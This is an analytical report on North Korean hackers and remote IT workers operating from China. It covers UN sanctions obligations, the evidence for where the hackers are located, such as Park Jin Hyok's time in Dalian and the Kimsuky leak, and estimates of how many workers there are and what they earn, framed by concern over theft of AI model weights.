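# North Korean hackers and IT workers in China, and what they suggest about policing the theft of AI model weights

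## Who are the North Koreans working online from China, and what do the rules require of China?

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), sends people abroad to make money over the internet. Some break into computer systems, and others work remotely as programmers for foreign companies that don't know they are North Korean. Most of the programmers abroad live in China, with teams in cities such as Shenyang and Dandong. But the UN Security Council required all member states, including China, to send home North Koreans earning income on their territory by 22 December 2019.

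Governments have worried about these people chiefly because their earnings help pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. A newer worry is the theft of AI model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can run it without having paid to train it. If North Koreans in China took part in such a theft, much would depend on whether the Chinese authorities stepped in. China already has duties to other states concerning these people.

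### Hackers and IT workers

A hacker, or cyber operator, serves in a North Korean unit that breaks into computer systems to spy, steal or disrupt. An IT worker writes software or does other computer work for foreign clients, usually remotely and under a false identity, and hands most of the income to a state body. Abroad, IT workers live in delegations, which are teams under a North Korean manager. A delegation usually operates through a front company, a firm that hides the state body its staff work for. IT workers also need facilitators, people of other nationalities who lend them a name, a bank account, an address or a computer.

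North Korean IT workers earn good money by their country's standards, but most of it goes to the state. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that reports on breaches of UN sanctions, estimates that an IT worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, an analysis by the North Korea research site 38 North. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts the state's share at 80 to 90 percent of wages for North Korean labourers abroad in general.

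*The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), the MSMT's main study of cyber activity, concluded that North Korean IT workers also carry out malicious operations and that many of them increasingly share methods and goals with the hacking units. According to one of the MSMT's eleven governments, in early 2024 Sin Chong Min, an IT worker manager in North Korea, developed a cryptocurrency game, DeTankWar, and a website to capture players' credentials and steal their coins. Over the same period, Microsoft traced a malicious game of the same name to a hacking group it calls Moonstone Sleet. Sin had past ties to a known IT company, but the MSMT found no other sign that Moonstone Sleet belongs to that company.

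In 2024 people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole about 17,400 ether, then worth $62.5 million, from Munchables, an online game built on digital collectibles. They exploited the game's smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically), but then struggled to get the money off the network on which the game ran. 38 North infers from this that the thieves had a developer's skills but few of a professional launderer's. It criticises the MSMT for treating IT workers as an extension of the hacking programme, when many may be there to earn wages, and for leaving open whether IT workers and hackers collaborate systematically or ad hoc.

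That criticism is fair, and it matters for any judgment about China. A delegation that builds websites for clients breaches sanctions without attacking anyone, and local police might see little harm in it. But the distinction only partly reassures employers, because the Munchables case shows that a developer with legitimate access can steal without ever joining a hacking unit.

### The chain of command

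Most of North Korea's hacking expertise sits in the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), the country's main foreign intelligence agency. The MSMT counts at least seven distinct hacking groups in the RGB's 3rd Bureau, spread over several institutes:

- The 110 Research Institute probably has the most staff and concentrates on making money. Its groups, which outsiders often lump together as "Lazarus Group", carried out the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, which infected more than 300,000 computers.
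- The 63 Research Center mostly spies. Its best-known group, Kimsuky, sends deceptive emails to officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers in order to read their files and correspondence.
- Office 970 runs a group called Andariel, which steals technical secrets from defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations for the weapons programmes.

Freelance IT work and hacking overlap even within the RGB, North Korea's intelligence agency, where a unit called the 722 Liaison Office does both. One of the eleven governments assesses that the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, probably has a direct line to individual units for major operations.

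The IT delegations mostly answer to other masters. Four bodies matter most for China, and the Security Council has put all of them on its sanctions list:

| State body | Its main business | Its IT teams, according to the MSMT | UN listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Day-to-day running of the nuclear weapons programme | Freelance teams, primarily in Shenyang and Dandong | 2016 |
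| Munitions Industry Department | Ballistic missiles; oversight of the nuclear programme | The largest number of IT companies, through its 313 General Bureau | 2016 |
| Ministry of National Defense | The armed forces; arms sales through its Bureau 53 | Teams under Bureaus 53 and 61, one of them in Shenyang | 2017 |
| Office 39 of the ruling party | Raising and managing money for the leadership | At least one delegation, in Dandong | 2016 |

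The security ministries also run some IT teams. Parts of the chart rest on earlier UN investigations, US sanctions notices and security companies' work. But for many of the links between a particular team and a particular bureau, the MSMT's footnotes cite only information from a participating state, meaning government intelligence that outsiders cannot inspect.

### What China offers that Pyongyang does not

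Some IT workers operate from inside North Korea, at facilities in Pyongyang, in the northeastern zone of Rason and in Sinuiju, across the river from Dandong. Few people in the country can reach the global internet, and a North Korean address would give away anyone posing as an American freelancer, so a Chinese connection is valuable. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) relays an MSMT finding that when entry to China became harder in 2025, one North Korean company leased a building in Sinuiju so that its staff could work over the Chinese internet without crossing the border.

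Besides an internet connection, the operators need someone to receive clients' payments and someone to turn cryptocurrency into cash. The MSMT found that North Korean operators relied heavily on Chinese infrastructure, banks and facilitators for both IT work and laundering. It identified at least fifteen Chinese banks through which they moved money from IT work or cryptocurrency thefts. It also said they depended heavily on Chinese over-the-counter traders, brokers who swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money in private deals. The report does not accuse the banks of knowing whose money it was.

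### What the Security Council requires

Three UN Security Council resolutions set out what China must do. The Council adopted them under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding on every member state. As a permanent member, China could have vetoed any of them.

The oldest is Resolution 2270 of March 2016, which put the RGB on the sanctions list. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016), the official account of the meeting, records a unanimous vote and Ukraine's thanks to the United States and China for drafting the text together. If a state determines that a North Korean diplomat or official (paragraph 13) or any foreigner (paragraph 14) is working for a listed body or helping to evade the sanctions, it must expel that person for repatriation. It may make an exception for a court case or for medical,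 safety or other humanitarian reasons, and the Council's sanctions committee can approve others. States must also freeze the assets of listed bodies and of anyone acting for them.

The duty to expel takes effect only when the host state itself "determines" that the resolution's conditions are met. If China never concludes that a certain programmer in Dandong works for the munitions department, it has no duty under that clause to expel him.

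Paragraph 17 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)*, adopted on 11 September 2017, then barred states from giving North Koreans work authorizations in connection with admission to their territory. The committee can approve exceptions in advance, case by case, for humanitarian aid, denuclearization or another purpose consistent with the resolutions. The ban didn't apply to anyone whose written contract predated the resolution, so it stopped new arrivals but let existing workers stay. Paragraph 18 prohibited joint ventures with North Korean entities or individuals and gave states 120 days to close existing ones, also allowing approved exceptions.

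Three months later, on 22 December 2017, the Security Council adopted *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, which dealt with North Koreans already working abroad. The vote was again unanimous (United Nations, 2017). Paragraph 8 requires each state to repatriate "all DPRK nationals earning income in that Member State's jurisdiction", including those whose older contracts had let them stay, immediately and at the latest within 24 months. The requirement also covers their government minders, whom the text calls "safety oversight attachés".

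A state may keep a person if it determines that they are its own national, or if the law, including refugee and human rights law, forbids their repatriation. The paragraph is also subject to the agreements that protect diplomats and United Nations staff. Every state had to send the Council two reports. The first, due by 22 March 2019, covered the people it had sent home in the first year, with an explanation if it had sent home fewer than half. The final report was due by 22 March 2020.

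This rule is stricter than the one from 2016. The test is whether a North Korean earns income in the state's jurisdiction, so the state doesn't have to determine whom the worker serves, and the type of visa doesn't matter. The paragraph also sets no condition on where the client is. On its natural reading, a North Korean programmer in Shenyang who bills a company in Texas earns income in China's jurisdiction, and the MSMT reads it that way.

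The wording about earning income fits hackers less well. An RGB officer who works from an apartment in China, stealing cryptocurrency, may earn nothing there that counts as income. The duty to expel under Resolution 2270 fits that officer better, but China must first find that the officer meets its terms. Neither rule covers the staff in the leased building in Sinuiju, because they are in North Korea and only the network they use is in China.

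### A voluntary norm on the use of territory

The United Nations also has a nonbinding norm for that situation. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm C* explains that, under norm (c), states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts carried out with information technology. A state that learns of such activity should make reasonable and proportionate efforts to end it.

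The norms are non-binding. The General Assembly welcomed them without a vote and called on states to be guided by them, according to *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute. No state has opposed them on record, although some have questioned their legitimacy or effectiveness. A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, took over the discussion in 2026.

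China's stated position goes further than the UN norm. Its statement on sovereignty in cyberspace, which CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* dates to 2021, lists "due diligence" among the obligations of states. Under this duty, no state shall knowingly allow its territory, or computer facilities and data under its government's control, to be used for activities that undermine the national security or interests of others. The UN norm covers only internationally wrongful acts, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether spying is one, but China's wording applies whether or not the activity is such an act. The statement also rules out cyber espionage against other states and names the theft of important data as an example. By that standard, China would have a duty not to let North Korean hackers use Chinese networks to steal from a foreign company, at least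 where the theft harmed another state's interests and Beijing knew of it.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this position. EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, says China is generally reluctant to spell out how existing international law applies online. The latest official statement, the Foreign Ministry's *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), condemns sabotage of critical infrastructure and calls for respect for "digital sovereignty", but it does not repeat the duty about territory. The omission may mean nothing, since the paper is short and does not withdraw the earlier position.

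China's responsibility under the rules then depends on the word "knowingly". The MSMT says that during 2024 some of its members gave China most of the China-related information in the 2025 report, including names.

### From the Panel of Experts to the MSMT

The Security Council created its own team of investigators, the Panel of Experts, in 2009 under Resolution 1874, and the panel operated for fifteen years. The UN secretary-general appointed its eight members, and it analysed breaches for the Council's sanctions committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

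The Council had to renew the panel's mandate regularly, and in March 2024 it failed to do so. According to Security Council Report (2024), an independent organisation that follows the Council, the United States circulated successive drafts that would stand unless a member objected by a deadline. China and Russia objected to the third and fourth drafts. In the vote on 28 March, thirteen members supported renewal, Russia vetoed it and China abstained, the Associated Press (2024) reported. Western governments accused Russia of protecting its purchases of North Korean weapons. China's representative remarked on how stringent the sanctions had become over the past decade, according to the United Nations record. Russia's veto ended the panel, which disbanded in April, but the sanctions stayed in force, including every duty in the three resolutions.

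In October 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to take over the work of the former UN panel. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a joint statement on the MSMT's 2025 report, they urged the Security Council to bring the panel back.

The MSMT is a group of wealthy democracies, most of them allies of the United States, that monitors UN sanctions. No Security Council resolution created it, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. Journalists sometimes mistake it for a UN body. Greig's report on its 2026 study appears under a headline about a "UN report" and refers to "UN investigators", though it also describes the MSMT, more accurately, as a US-led international committee. The mistake is easy to make because the group took over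 the work of a real UN panel, cites UN resolutions on nearly every page of its reports and numbers them much as the United Nations does.

North Korea has used this against the MSMT, dismissing it after the 2026 report as a US-backed "ghost group" engaged in unlawful interference, as Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*. The complaint is about the group's standing and does not by itself refute what the group found. The MSMT says it has high confidence in its findings but cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it uses. It gave 35 countries advance notice before publishing in 2026 and printed substantive replies. Its reports are the most detailed public source on North Koreans working online from China since the panel closed. But the governments that produce them have a side in the dispute, and readers have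 to take on trust any finding that rests only on those governments' intelligence.

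## What shows that North Korean hackers have worked from Chinese cities?

The best public evidence that North Korean hackers have lived in China concerns Park Jin Hyok, whom US prosecutors charged over the attack on Sony Pictures and several other hacks. His emails show that he was in Dalian, a port in Liaoning province, from about late 2010 until late 2013 or early 2014. They are much weaker evidence that he hacked anyone from there. The evidence for other cities and later years comes from defectors, bank records and the hours at which hackers work, all of which can mislead.

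### A defector's account of Shenyang

The best-known claim comes from Kim Heung-kwang, a former computer science professor who left North Korea in 2004. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, summarises him as saying that the North Korean government owned a restaurant, a hotel and other businesses in Shenyang, and that the city also had a secret network of hackers called Bureau 121. Bureau 121 is a common name for the RGB's hacking force, although the MSMT lists its units under other names. Press accounts have placed some of the hackers in the Chilbosan, a Shenyang hotel that North Koreans ran with a Chinese partner.

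Kim may well be right, since someone who taught computing in North Korea would probably know people who later joined the hacking units. But he had left by 2004, so his account of later years must come from others, and outsiders can't check who those sources were or what they saw.

The US Army's manual *North Korean Tactics* (2020) offers some support. The Army wrote that many of Bureau 121's hackers work in other countries, such as Belarus, China, India, Malaysia and Russia. The manual puts the bureau's membership at more than 6,000, up from at least 1,000 in 2010, according to Packet Storm's *US Army report says many North Korean hackers operate from abroad*. That figure covers the whole bureau, including an electronic warfare regiment of 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers who, the Army believes, work from bases inside North Korea.

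Security companies also mention Shenyang. Intel 471's *The Phrack leak* (2025) says that an RGB unit called Office 414 "is believed to be located in Shenyang", but the company doesn't say who believes this or why. Intel 471 also describes Office 414 as part of Lab 110, another name for the 110 Research Institute. The MSMT's entry on Office 414 instead describes it as a separate liaison office under the RGB's 3rd Bureau, and doesn't mention Shenyang.

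When the press, the Army, security companies and the FBI all repeat such a claim, they may be drawing on the same few defectors, so they may not be four independent sources. The FBI has relied partly on press accounts. In the 2018 case against Park, the agent who wrote the affidavit said he had "reviewed published reporting" that North Korean hackers used front companies, including some in China.

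The Chilbosan hotel closed in January 2018, at Resolution 2375's deadline for shutting joint ventures. The closure doesn't confirm the story about hackers, because the same rule also closed North Korean restaurants. It also doesn't show where any hackers in the hotel went afterwards.

### Park Jin Hyok in Dalian

The evidence about Dalian is much firmer because it comes largely from the North Koreans' own correspondence. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) accuses Park of conspiring in the Sony attack, the theft from Bangladesh's central bank and the WannaCry outbreak. FBI agent Nathan Shields, who wrote the supporting affidavit, drew on about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and on about 85 formal requests to foreign countries.

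Park worked for Chosun Expo, a front company that earned foreign currency for Lab 110. When it announced the charges, the US Department of Justice said he had worked there for more than a decade. The MSMT also links the company to the 722 Liaison Office, the RGB unit that does both freelance programming and hacking.

Shields reconstructed Park's time in Dalian from several kinds of record:

- On 23 September 2010, someone opened an email account in the name "Jin Hyok Park" over a China Unicom connection in Dalian.
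- In January 2011, a Chosun Expo manager told a foreign client with programmers in Dalian that a developer called "Pak Jin Hek" would join the team. The attached résumé had his photograph and date of birth. It listed a degree from Kim Chaek University of Technology in Pyongyang and employment at Chosun Expo since 2002.
- On 29 April 2011, the account sent itself a message with the subject "My Current Location" and a map link to a street corner in Dalian.
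- In May 2011, "Mr. Jin Hyok" told someone that by September he would have lived in Dalian for a year, after three years of going back and forth for work. He planned to go home that month to marry, and was looking for a way to return for good.
- In 2012 and 2013, he sent most of his signed work emails from Dalian connections.
- In September 2013, a colleague listed him among "dismissed personnel" and gave his passport number. By February 2014 another email described him as already dismissed.

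These records support one another, and the people who wrote them had little reason to fake their location. A man telling someone about his wedding plans, for example, would gain nothing by lying about which city he lived in.

North Korea's foreign ministry said in September 2018 that Park did not exist and that the country had nothing to do with the attacks. The case has not gone to trial, and a complaint only has to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof of guilt. Still, the ministry's denial doesn't explain the résumé, the passport number or the three years of work emails.

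According to the US Department of Justice, Park and his team in Dalian wrote ordinary software for paying clients around the world, some of whom knew they were employing North Koreans. He appears to have been back in North Korea by 2014, before the attack on Sony that November. Shields writes, in general terms, that members of the conspiracy worked from both North Korea and China, but the malicious activity he traced between early 2014 and the end of 2015 came from four North Korean internet addresses.

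A few details connect the Dalian years with hacking. In March 2011 someone using Park's account emailed a tool called Proxymini to the same account from an internet connection in Dalian. Proxymini sets up a relay that can hide where internet traffic comes from, but it is freely available and has harmless uses. In September 2012 someone signing as Jin Hyok sent a work email through an anonymising service that the hackers also used.

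The most suggestive detail is a password-protected file from 27 August 2013, when Park still seems to have been in Dalian. The file was in online storage belonging to "Kim Hyon Woo", a false identity connected with the attacks on Sony and Bangladesh's central bank. The only other account with access to the file was one that Park used. So at least one user of Park's account either ran the false identity or worked closely with whoever did.

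But several North Koreans shared these accounts. Shields could show that Park was one of the users, but not that he was the one using them each time. The shared file could have belonged to a colleague in Pyongyang.

Park's case therefore shows that a hacking unit's front company kept a rotating team in Dalian. Someone on such a team probably did some hacking there, but the affidavit doesn't prove it. Park's stay also predates the three UN resolutions that now require China to expel or send home people like him.

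### The other defendants and a bank account in Dandong

In December 2020 a grand jury in Los Angeles charged Park again, along with Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), made public in February 2021, describes all three as members of RGB units. It alleges that they lived in North Korea but at times "traveled to and worked from other countries", including China and Russia, while employed by RGB units.

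That allegation is more direct than the one about Park's programming team, because it puts members of the hacking units themselves at work in China. But the passage names no city and gives no travel dates, and the charged conspiracy runs from September 2009 to December 2020. Jon's aliases, "Quan Jiang" and "Alex Jiang", sound Chinese but are little evidence of where he worked, since a hacker can pick such a name anywhere.

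The MSMT links Jon to Dandong through a bank account. It found that in 2017 a Chinese cryptocurrency trader called Zhang Yujun laundered stolen bitcoin and paid the proceeds into an account that Jon held at the Agricultural Bank of China there, in the name of Wang Yanhong. The MSMT cites only information from a participating state for this, and it doesn't explain how that government knew the account was Jon's.

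Even if the finding is right, it is better evidence of where Jon's money was than of where he was. He might have lived in Dandong or crossed the river occasionally, or he might have stayed in Pyongyang while a colleague or a Chinese facilitator withdrew the cash.

More recent bank records are good evidence that hackers still had access to Chinese banks in 2024, but they don't show where the hackers were either, since a card is easy to carry across a border or hand to someone else. The MSMT lists three bank cards belonging to one North Korean hacker, all in the name Zhang Meihong, from the Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank. In this case, it says, North Koreans ran the accounts themselves under Chinese identities, instead of having Chinese citizens run them. During 2024, hackers also sent cryptocurrency to traders in China, who then paid money onto cards the hackers controlled.

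Chinese accomplices are easier to locate than the hackers themselves. According to the MSMT, two employees of a company in Shenzhen, Ye Dinrong and Tan Yongzhi, helped North Korean hackers obtain forged identity documents, plan cryptocurrency thefts and launder the proceeds between 2020 and 2022. This doesn't show that the hackers were in Shenzhen too, because people can plan a theft over a messaging app.

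### How investigators work out where a hacker is

Without letters or a passport number, investigators have to rely on technical traces. They usually start with an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Email providers record the IP address used for each log-in, and public registers list the carrier that holds each block of addresses, often with a region. North Korea's own addresses are easy to recognise because only 1,024 were assigned directly to the country, according to the US Department of Justice.

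Next, investigators must decide whether the address belongs to the person or to a relay. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through its own server, so websites receive the server's address instead of the user's. Hackers can also route traffic through a computer they have infected. The hackers in Park's case used both methods, and Chosun Expo's staff also borrowed their clients' machines.

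An IP address can be misleading about where a user is. In one of Shields's examples, from October 2016, someone logged out of a Chosun Expo email account from a North Korean address and, a few seconds later, someone logged in to it from an American one. The American address belonged to a server that Chosun Expo's staff in Dalian had set up for a client in 2013. In June 2015, a log-in to one of Park's accounts seemed to come from Namibia. Shields found no evidence that Park or his close associates had travelled to such places.

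Investigators therefore look for slips and for long runs of log-ins. One log-in made when a hacker forgets to use a VPN can be more useful than a hundred made through one. Investigators can also check whether the same device opened two supposedly unrelated accounts.

A Chinese IP address does not by itself show that a hacker was in China. A North Korean in Pyongyang can connect through a VPN exit in China, and one in Sinuiju can use the Chinese internet directly. People also lie about their location. In February 2015 a "Mr. Kim Jin" contacted an American technology company, gave one of Park's email addresses, and claimed to be in China. He was connecting through the Netherlands, and Park had probably been back in North Korea for about a year.

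IP address ranges are often better evidence of who a hacker works for than of where the hacker is. The MSMT links the 722 Liaison Office's devices to nine consecutive IP addresses, and to activity across a separate block of 256. If an intrusion came from one of those nine, an investigator would have reason to suspect the unit, but would still have to find out where its staff were working.

Language and clock settings have similar limits. In WannaCry's files, FBI analysts found traces of a Korean character set and a time stamp suggesting that the author's computer was set to UTC+9, the time in Seoul. The character set fits South Korea at least as well as North Korea, and the clock setting fits South Korea better, because North Korea had moved its clocks to UTC+8:30 in August 2015, before the 2017 outbreak. The FBI's case against North Korea rested mainly on other evidence, such as code that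 WannaCry shared with earlier North Korean malware.

North Korea has since gone back to UTC+9, while the whole of China uses UTC+8. Suppose a hacking group starts work every day at midnight UTC and stops at 8 a.m. UTC. In Pyongyang that is a working day from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. In Shenyang it runs from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., which is also quite normal. The relation is simple:

Start in UTC = local start − hours ahead of UTC

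Pyongyang: 0 = 9 − 9

Shenyang: 0 = 8 − 8

The analyst observes only the zero on the left and doesn't know either number on the right. Even a thousand days of midnight starts can't show which of the two cities the hackers work in, unless someone already knows what time their office opens. Working hours could never distinguish Shenyang from Dalian or Shenzhen, because all of China keeps the same time.

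Holidays are more useful, since each country has some that the other doesn't. A group that stops working on Chinese holidays but works through North Korean ones is probably following a Chinese calendar. But there are only a few holidays in a year, and the two countries share some of them, such as Lunar New Year. This pattern also can't distinguish a North Korean living in China from a Chinese hacker.

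### The embassy campaign of 2025

That last ambiguity affects a 2025 finding by the security company Trellix, which described a campaign against at least 19 embassies and foreign ministries. The Record's *North Korea-linked hackers target embassies in Seoul in new espionage campaign* summarises it. The hackers posed as diplomats and sent attachments that looked like meeting minutes, ambassadors' letters or invitations, but installed a program that gave them full control of the victim's computer.

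Trellix attributed the campaign to Kimsuky, the RGB's best-known espionage group. It then noticed that the hackers kept closely to Chinese working hours, stopped for China's national holidays and worked through those of both Koreas. Trellix suggested that the hackers were working from Chinese territory or that Kimsuky was using Chinese contractors.

The working hours add little, for the reason above. The holiday pattern is better evidence, because a team in Pyongyang that took North Korean holidays off would be unlikely to produce it. But the campaign began in March, and China has only three public holidays in spring and summer, so the comparison depends on only a few dates.

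Trellix's second explanation, that Kimsuky hired Chinese contractors, would mean the people at the keyboards were in China but weren't North Korean. The holiday pattern supports both explanations equally. To conclude that North Koreans were working in China, one has to trust the attribution to Kimsuky and have a separate reason to rule out contractors. *The Record* adds that US officials have said North Korean cyber units often work from China and Russia. That makes the first explanation more believable, but it isn't evidence about this particular campaign. Trellix didn't identify a city.

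### The leaked "Kim" workstation

In August 2025 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published an article by two people calling themselves Saber and cyb0rg. They had broken into a virtual workstation and a private server belonging to another hacker, whom they called "Kim", and had copied about nine gigabytes of data in June. This included nearly 20,000 browsing history entries, records of phishing attacks on South Korean agencies, and the source code of the South Korean foreign ministry's email system.

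Saber and cyb0rg concluded that Kim probably belonged to Kimsuky, partly because Kim kept strict office hours, from about 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Pyongyang time. They were hardly neutral, since they mocked the North Korean leader in an illustration and wrote that Kim hacked "for all the wrong reasons."

Within a month, two security companies had studied the files and reached different conclusions. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) describes a North Korean operator who used Chinese resources and may have been working inside China. Intel 471 thought it slightly more likely that Kim served Chinese interests. They were looking at much the same clues:

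| Clue | If Kim is North Korean | If Kim is Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Computer clock at UTC+9 | Matches Pyongyang, as DomainTools notes | Kim may keep the same hours as contacts in North Korea, or use a system set to their time |
| Work from 9 to 5, Pyongyang time | An ordinary office day in Pyongyang | An ordinary day of 8 to 4 in China; Intel 471 adds that North Korean hackers tend to work far longer |
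| Days off on Chinese holidays | Kim lives in China | A Chinese employee's normal time off |
| Searches and translations in Simplified Chinese | Kim works in China or on Chinese-language systems | Chinese is Kim's native language |
| Stolen South Korean government keys | South Korea is Kimsuky's usual target | Beijing also wants to know Seoul's plans |
| Interest in Taiwanese government sites | Kimsuky is widening its targets, perhaps to suit China | Taiwan is an obvious target for China |
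| Settings for a web domain from an earlier Kimsuky campaign | Kim took part in that campaign | Another group reused an old domain |
| Attack code matching that of a Chinese espionage group | The Chinese group shared or sold it | Kim has contacts among Chinese hackers |

The main disagreement is about language. DomainTools finds strong linguistic evidence that Kim is North Korean, because Kim's system handled Korean text and Kim used software to extract the text from Korean security documents. But anyone spying on South Korea would collect Korean documents and need to read them. Intel 471 found that Kim translated error messages, websites and documents into Simplified Chinese and seemed to know only basic Korean. A native Korean speaker would have had little reason to translate them into Chinese.

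Intel 471 also argues that Kim probably didn't plant these clues, since they come from Kim's own workstation rather than from traces on a victim's network. That seems right, because few hackers would fake thousands of private searches, even if they might well leave false trails for a victim's investigators.

On this evidence Kim was probably a native Chinese speaker, and the leak reveals little about where North Koreans work. Intel 471 itself is more cautious, saying that the files don't settle the question and suggesting that Kim could be a contractor who serves both countries.

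The leak also can't count as new evidence that North Korean hackers work in Chinese border cities if we accept DomainTools' reading of it, because that reading already assumes they do. DomainTools explains the Chinese traces by citing "longstanding intelligence" that the hackers work from border cities such as Shenyang and Dandong. That is a reasonable way to interpret an odd set of files if the intelligence is sound.

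### How strong is the evidence, and how recent?

The evidence below is ranked by how well it supports the claim that North Korean hackers have worked in China. An item ranks higher if it identifies a person and a place, and if outsiders can check it.

| Rank | Evidence | Period | Place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park's emails, log-ins and résumé | 2010 to early 2014 | Dalian | Mostly shows ordinary programming |
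| 2 | US indictment of Park, Jon and Kim Il | 2009 to 2020 | China | An allegation without cities or travel dates |
| 3 | Jon's bank account | 2017 | Dandong | Rests on unpublished intelligence; locates money |
| 4 | Trellix's holiday pattern | 2025 | China | Could reflect Chinese contractors |
| 5 | Kim Heung-kwang's account and the claims that echo it | Mostly before 2018 | Shenyang | Second-hand, and hard to trace to its origin |
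| 6 | Hackers' bank cards | 2024 | Chinese banks | Cards can be used elsewhere |
| 7 | The "Kim" workstation | 2025 | Possibly China | The user was probably a native Chinese speaker |

Some of these rankings are debatable. A reader who trusts the governments behind the MSMT might put Jon's account second, and one who thinks Kimsuky is unlikely to hire Chinese contractors could move Trellix's finding up. It would be much harder to argue that anything else on the list is stronger evidence than Park's emails.

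Only the bank cards, the embassy campaign and the workstation date entirely from after 2019, and they rank fourth, sixth and seventh. None of them places an identified North Korean hacker in a named Chinese city. The indictment extends a year past December 2019, the UN deadline for China to send these people home, but doesn't say whether anyone worked from China during that year. The case that hackers stayed after the deadline is therefore plausible but largely circumstantial.

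North Korean hackers may still be working from Chinese cities without public evidence of it. Park's rotation in Dalian had ended by February 2014, but the public learned of it only in September 2018, after a long FBI investigation of a series of major attacks. If a similar team was working in Shenyang or Dandong in 2023, nobody may have obtained the emails that would prove it, or the emails may still be sealed.

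## How many North Korean IT workers are in China, and how do their teams work?

North Korean IT workers in China are much better documented than North Korean hackers there. The MSMT estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 of the workers lived there in early 2025, about four-fifths of all those abroad. It has also published addresses, passport numbers or bank details for several teams. The best-documented teams are small groups in flats and factory dormitories, and one worker often holds several jobs under different names. Their income is harder to estimate because the published figures for the number of workers and for their earnings are not very consistent with each other.

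### How many are there?

The MSMT calls its estimates conservative but says it has high confidence in them. The last column below multiplies each estimate by $10,000 a month, the MSMT's average for workers abroad.

| Place | IT workers, early 2025 | Yearly earnings at $10,000 a month each |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,000 to 1,500 | $120 to $180 million |
| North Korea | 450 to 1,200 | $54 to $144 million |
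| Russia | 150 to 300 | $18 to $36 million |
| Laos | 20 to 40 | $2 to $5 million |
| Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania | About 10 to 45 | $1 to $5 million |
| Total | About 1,630 to 3,085 | $196 to $370 million |

The table omits Cambodia, where the MSMT believes there are some IT workers but doesn't know how many.

In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts put the number of IT workers abroad much higher, at 3,000 to 10,000. The MSMT's comparable total, excluding workers inside North Korea, is about 1,200 to 1,900, which it rounds to between 1,000 and 2,000.

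Part of the gap is probably a real decline. One of the MSMT's member governments thinks there may have been 3,000 IT workers abroad in 2021 and another 1,000 at home. If so, the number abroad fell by a third to two-thirds in about four years. North Korea brought many workers home during and after the pandemic and has built more places for them to work inside the country. In 2024 China also sent back North Korean workers, including some IT workers, in groups of up to a few hundred.

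But the two bodies probably also counted differently. A conservative estimate leaves out people for whom there is little evidence. The top of the Panel's range is more than three times the bottom, so it must allow for many people nobody had seen. One government told the MSMT that North Korea had kept increasing the number of IT teams it sends out, which is hard to reconcile with a steep fall in the number of workers unless the teams have become much smaller.

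US officials use larger numbers too. When prosecutors charged nine people over one scheme in 2025, the FBI said North Korea had "trained and deployed thousands of IT workers", according to the US Department of Justice. That phrase could cover everyone North Korea has trained over many years, including people who work from Pyongyang, so it doesn't contradict the MSMT.

The MSMT's estimates appear to be the newest public breakdown by country, but they are nearly two years old, and China's share may have fallen since. Russia expected between 350 and 1,800 additional North Korean IT workers in 2025, many of them on student visas. If the higher number arrived, Russia now hosts more than the MSMT estimated for China. The MSMT's 2026 report also found that entering China became harder in 2025.

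### Do the numbers add up?

The MSMT estimates that IT workers earned North Korea $350 to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. But multiplying its own headcount by its average wage gives only $196 to $370 million. The two ranges overlap only between $350 and $370 million, so both can be right only if the number of workers is near the top of its range and their total earnings are near the bottom of theirs.

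Taking the middle of each range shows the size of the problem:

Average monthly income = yearly earnings ÷ (workers × 12)

$575 million ÷ (2,360 × 12) ≈ $20,300

So a typical worker would have to bring in about twice the reported average. There are several possible explanations.

**The average of $10,000 a month might be too low.** The MSMT takes this figure from press reports, but also gives $10,000 as the minimum monthly quota for each worker. If every worker met that quota, the average would have to be higher, because the MSMT says the best workers can earn up to $100,000 a month.

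However, the records of actual teams suggest that many workers miss the quota. The MSMT lists jobs held by thirteen people at one company in Shenyang and Dandong, and estimates what they earned from them:

| Period | Earnings of the thirteen | Per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.5 million | $9,600 |
| 2023 | $1 million | $6,400 |
| First half of 2024 | $350,000 | $4,500 |

A team of nineteen in Laos probably earned about $1.2 million between March 2023 and June 2024, or roughly $4,000 per person per month. This estimate assumes that everyone worked throughout and that investigators found all the money, so the real figure could be higher, but the estimate doesn't support an average of $20,000.

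They also fit 38 North's typical range of $3,500 to $10,000, although in the MSMT's report $3,500 is the lowest target that one manager in Russia set for his staff.

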